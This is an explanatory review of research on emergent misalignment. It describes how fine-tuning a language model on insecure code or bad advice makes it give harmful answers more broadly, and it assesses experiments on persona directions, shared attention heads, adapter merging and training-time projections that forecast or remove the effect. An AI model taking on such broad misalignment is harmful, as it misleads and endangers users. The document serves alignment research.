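Emergent misalignment is hard to forecast because the training data and the resulting harmful behaviour share no topic. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It did so 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. Training on the same code largely avoided the effect when the code was presented as material for a security course.

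*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested forecasting, addition and removal on one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Many of the experiments use three "model organisms", LoRA fine-tunes that Turner and colleagues (2025) made misaligned by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme-sports recommendations. A judge model rated answers from 0 to 100, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

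The main measure is the misalignment margin, which is continuous. For each of 75 prompts, Nadaf stored pairs of similar-length answers, one misaligned and one aligned, sampled from the organisms. The margin is the log-probability of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one, in nats (natural-log units). It averaged about −79 before fine-tuning, so the original model gave the aligned answers much higher probability.

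### Forecasting from the first training step

Because Adam's first step depends only on the signs of the gradient of the training loss L, the first-order prediction for the margin M is proportional to

−∇M·sign(∇L),

with both gradients taken at the starting weights. Nadaf computed this for each prompt, then trained on insecure code and on the security-course version, using three random seeds for each.

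Across prompts, the prediction correlated with the measured change in the margin at r = 0.77 to 0.80, from the first checkpoint at step 20 to the last at step 375. The prediction was made before training, and most of the attribution studies made no such forecast. But a correlation tests only whether the prediction captures which prompts move more than others. The prediction did not give the size of the change, because the slope that converts it into nats was fitted to the results.

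The margin also did not grow in proportion to the number of steps. In training on insecure code, it had risen by 37.4 nats at step 20 and by 39.5 at step 375, so multiplying the first step's effect by the number of steps would have predicted the change badly.

Most of the correlation arises because some prompts move easily under any training. The predictions for the two datasets correlated at 0.99 across prompts, and the predictions for one dataset matched the other's results almost as well as its own. The first step correctly predicted more movement from insecure code than from the security-course version, by about 8%, and the final difference was 13% (39.5 nats against 35.0).

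The judged answers don't show this difference. Across 400 answers per run, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time and models trained on the security-course version 4.5–8.0%, the reverse of what Betley and colleagues found. The first-step prediction also doesn't separate good data from bad. It was higher for harmless chat than for insecure code, and higher still when Nadaf shuffled the insecure answers among the prompts.

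Finished updates align much less closely with the margin's initial gradient than a first step does. The cosine similarity was about 0.003 for the three organisms, compared with 0.019 for the first step on insecure code and 0.000003 for a random direction. Nadaf rescaled the finished updates to a common length for this comparison, so it doesn't show how close ∇M·Δθ comes to the margin's actual increase, which was roughly 30 nats for each organism.

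### Directions that several fine-tunes share

Fine-tuning on different kinds of bad advice seems to change the same thing inside the model. For each fine-tuned model, Soligo and colleagues (2025), whose results Nadaf summarises, subtracted the average activations on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones. The resulting directions had cosine similarities above 0.8 between models in all but four layers. Removing one such direction from the activations at every layer cut one model's misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing directions taken from one model also reduced misalignment by 78% and 90% in models trained on other data. All these models started from the same checkpoint, so the results don't show that independently pretrained models would have similar directions.

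The agreement holds in the activations but only partly in the weights. In a model with a single rank-1 adapter, the direction the adapter added to the activations had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction. Removing the misalignment direction from the adapter's weights lowered misalignment from 17% to 13%.

Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2026) likewise found an internal feature that was active in every misaligned model they examined. They could raise or lower misalignment by changing the feature's strength.

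Nadaf looked for such a structure in the original model, before any harmful training. The model read the same text twice, once after a prompt describing its author as reckless and once after a prompt describing them as careful. The difference in activations gave four "persona" directions for each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. The four sets overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, where chance is 0.0008. Directions for writing style overlapped even more across domains (0.80), but only 18% of the shared persona subspace lay inside the shared style subspace, so the persona directions don't just capture style.

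Adding a persona direction to the original model's activations made it misaligned without any training. As the strength rose from 0.15 to 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 times the activations' typical length, the misaligned share of answers rose from 0.3% to 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. A random vector had no effect at these strengths. The share was far from proportional to the strength, but its log-odds rose by similar amounts in the last two steps (1.4 and 1.2), so a linear forecast of the log-odds would have worked reasonably well from 0.20 to 0.30. The first increase is too uncertain to use, because 0.3% is about two answers out of 700.

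Haseeb and Tahir (2026) asked in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* whether the same components are responsible for misalignment in different organisms. They trained three organisms from the smaller Qwen2.5-3B and studied the attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions in a text. They copied the heads' outputs, one at a time, from each organism into the original model, and ranked the heads by how far this moved the activations towards that organism's misalignment direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three organisms.

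They then replaced the top five heads' outputs in each organism with the original model's.

| Organism | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers each, but the top heads beat all ten random sets in every organism. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between organisms. Haseeb and Tahir inserted these heads' outputs from one organism into another and measured how much of the second organism's own effect they reproduced. Outputs from the financial organism reproduced 110% of the effect in the medical one, while the reverse swap reproduced 59%.

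### Adding updates from four domains

If four updates push a model in the same direction and the model responds linearly, adding them should push it about four times as far as one alone. Nadaf trained one adapter on each of the four domains, then added all four at full strength. For comparison, Nadaf also trained one model on a mixture of the same data and another on a harmless mixture of the same size.

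The measure chosen in advance was the change in the log-probability of the misaligned answers alone. The four adapters, applied separately, raised this log-probability by 108.6, 117.9, 122.8 and 122.9 nats, a total of 472.2. The merged model raised it by 115.6 nats, less than three of the four adapters did individually. The interaction term, as defined at the start, is therefore −356.6 nats, so the effects are far from additive.

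The measure saturates in the same way when training uses more data from one domain. Training on an eighth of the insecure code data raised it by 105.6 nats, and training on all of the data raised it by 111.8. Each adapter had apparently learned most of what the four had in common, so adding them repeated the same change.

Nadaf concentrates on a different quantity, the gap between joint training and merging.

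| Rise in nats | Misaligned answers | Aligned answers | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four adapters merged | 115.6 | 62.1 | 53.5 |
| Joint training, bad data | 128.2 | 83.9 | 44.4 |
| Joint training, harmless data | 115.2 | 77.2 | 38.0 |

Joint training raised the misaligned answers' log-probability by 12.6 nats more than merging did, well below the 47.3 nats that Nadaf had set in advance as a meaningful effect. On the full margin, joint training comes out 9.2 nats lower than merging, because it also made the aligned answers much more likely. Nadaf doesn't explain why the aligned answers gained. Perhaps both kinds of answer came from fine-tuned organisms and share a style that any training on short, direct answers would make more likely.

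Nadaf's view is that the model infers what kind of author wrote its training data. The gap of 12.6 nats supports this view on the assumption that joint training and merging would produce the same model if updates merely accumulated. That assumption holds only if the gradients stay fixed during training. In ordinary joint training, the gradients shrink once the model has learned what the domains share, whereas merging adds that shared part four times. Joint training could therefore outperform merging even if the model infers nothing about authors. The harmless mixture is a better control for this, and the bad mixture's difference from it has the same sign on both measures (13.0 and 6.3 nats).

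The judged answers don't establish Nadaf's conclusion that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more domains makes broad misalignment worse. The four-domain model was misaligned 26.9% of the time, compared with an average of 15.4% for single-domain models, but the difference was within the margin of error. The rates for finance alone (29.9%) and code with finance (41.0%) were both higher than the four-domain rate. Judged misalignment was clearly higher with bad data than with harmless data, which gave a rate of 1.0%.

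### Subtracting the persona part of an update

To try to repair the three organisms, Nadaf subtracted the part of each one's update that writes to the persona directions, but this barely changed the margin.

Linear reasoning predicts this failure. The persona part was only about 0.3% of the update. A random subspace of the same size, 12 dimensions out of 5,120, would contain 0.23% of the update's squared length by chance, so the persona share is barely above chance. The whole update raised the margin by 30 nats, so if the persona part has an average effect for its size, removing it should lower the margin by about 0.09 nats. The measured drops were 0.03, 0.15 and 0.09 nats, which are too small to be precise but give no evidence of a nonlinear response. The mistake was to assume that an activation direction that controls behaviour must also be a large part of the weight change.

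A second edit removed the persona directions from the output of six weight matrices in the original model. Nadaf then injected a persona direction, as before, to test whether the edited model was harder to misalign. It was not, since the margin began to rise at the same strength and rose about 21% faster. Nadaf takes this as evidence that weight edits hide misalignment without removing it, but the test was almost certain to give this result, because injection adds the direction directly to the activations and the edit left the later layers that respond to it mostly unchanged.

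The organisms' updates do concentrate in other directions. Nadaf used the three finished organisms to find eight directions in the outputs of their weight changes. In a new fine-tune on financial advice, these directions accounted for 17% of the squared length of the LoRA factors that write to the activations, compared with 0.16% expected by chance. Nadaf only blocked the part of the update along these directions during training. Subtracting it from a finished update would be a much better test of removal.

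Blocking it lowered the final margin by 0.54 nats, compared with 0.15 for eight random directions. Without the block, training raised the margin by roughly 45 nats, so constraining 17% of the update removed about 1% of the effect. Training can presumably reach much the same result through other directions. As an unwanted side effect, the block also removed more than 60% of the model's margin for complying rather than refusing when asked to play a villain or explain malware.

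### Blocking the persona directions during training

Nadaf's strongest result comes from acting on the activations during training. At three layers, every forward pass removed the persona component from the activations:

h → h − QQᵀh,

where the columns of Q are the persona directions. Nadaf switched this projection off before testing. Training on risky financial advice normally made 27.7% of answers misaligned. With the persona directions removed during training, the figure was 0.0% over 2,100 answers, and with random directions removed it was 27.5%.

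After the projection, the share of financial answers that gave the bad advice the model was trained to give also fell, from 90% to 0%. Nadaf measured this drop and the drop in broader misalignment with the same alignment score, so anything that raised this score on all answers would produce both. Bad financial advice may also depend on the same persona as the broader misalignment. The two are still separable, since *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) found that models can learn the narrow behaviour alone, although the solution that produces broad misalignment is more stable and efficient.

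Another possible explanation is that the model learned the bad advice in a form that works only while the projection is on, because it was trained with part of its activations removed and tested with that part restored. Testing the model with the projection still on would help rule this out. The control that removes random directions doesn't rule it out, because those directions account for far less of the activations than the persona directions do, so removing them changes the network less.

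Removing the persona directions helped much less once a model was misaligned, lowering one model organism's misalignment rate from 27.9% to 17.7%. Soligo and colleagues reduced misalignment much more, but they took their direction from a misaligned model and removed it at every layer.

Nadaf also removed the persona directions from the weight gradient, so that training could not change the weights along them. Filtering the gradient this way barely changed misalignment (26.6% with the filter and 26.7% without it) or how well the model learned the narrow task (82% and 80%).

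The arithmetic of a single layer suggests why. If training changes both a layer's weights W and its input x, its output changes by

ΔW·x + W·Δx + ΔW·Δx.

The filter removes the persona component only from the two terms that contain ΔW. The original weights can still write to the persona directions when earlier layers change the input to those weights. Projecting the activations removes the component from every term.

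A third run kept only the persona part of the gradient and produced 11.5% misaligned answers. If the two parts had additive effects, training on both should give about 38% (11.5% plus 26.6%), but it gave 26.7%. This isn't a strict test of additivity, because these were separate training runs rather than two halves of one finished update. The results do suggest that the persona part is sufficient for some misalignment and unnecessary for the rest. A method that ranks directions by the effect of removing them would miss this.

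### Sudden transitions during training

Turner and colleagues also reported that a model with a rank-1 adapter switches sharply from aligned to misaligned during training. If so, a forecast from the early steps could miss the change. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment by training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice.

A transition shows up as a sharp turn in the path of the adapter's weights. To detect one, Rao and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t), where v(t) is one of the adapter's vectors at step t. The similarity is −1 on a straight path and +1 if the path doubles back. They found a spike near step 200, as the earlier work had led them to expect, but it didn't coincide with a rise in misaligned answers. The spike did not return when they next trained the model on safe advice and then on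 risky advice again.

The comparison is flawed because the spike comes from the rank-1 adapter, while the misalignment curve comes from a rank-32 adapter. A bent path also doesn't by itself imply a jump in behaviour. A rank-1 adapter's path can bend simply because the factor that starts at random values receives no gradient until the other has grown from zero.

Rao and colleagues also found that a superficial feature of the data, in this case answer length, can produce what looks like an abrupt change. Forty examples of safe advice seemed to realign the misaligned model almost at once, and further bad advice then had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

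The rate of answers judged misaligned can make a gradual change look sudden, just as refusal counts can. In one of Nadaf's model organisms, more than four-fifths of the answers scored either 20 or 30, the two scores on either side of the cutoff for misalignment. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), which didn't study misalignment, describes a related effect in small language models, where sharp jumps in probability during fine-tuning turned out to be smooth crossings of the range in which the softmax saturates.

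Nadaf's margin avoids the cutoff and shows no jump between steps 20 and 375. This doesn't settle the question, because about 95% of the rise came before step 20, a period with no measurements, and the adapters had rank 32. The margin is also a poor guide to how misaligned a model is.

| Model | Rise in margin (nats) | Judged misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on insecure code | 39.5 | 1.8–5.2% |
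| Trained on four harmless domains | 38.0 | 1.0% |
| Published organism | about 30 | 27.9% |
| Original model with persona direction injected | about 20 | 45.4% |

Nadaf warns against comparing judged rates between experiments, because the questions and scoring rules differ. But gaps this large are hard to explain that way, and the order is nearly the reverse of what a measure of misalignment should give. The margin adds up log-probabilities over whole answers, so many small changes in wording can outweigh the few words that make an answer harmful.

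An average per token may work better. Haseeb and Tahir used one to measure their organisms' preference for misaligned answers. Replacing the three shared heads lowered this preference by 0.057 in the medical organism, 0.100 in the sports one and 0.120 in the financial one. Replacing the top five heads lowered the judged rates by 16, 31 and 38 percentage points, almost in proportion to the drops in preference. This is weak evidence, because it covers only three organisms and compares results from two different sets of heads, but the measure at least ranks the effects correctly. Nobody has tracked it step by step through a rank-1 run, which would show whether the preference jumps or only the count of misaligned answers does.
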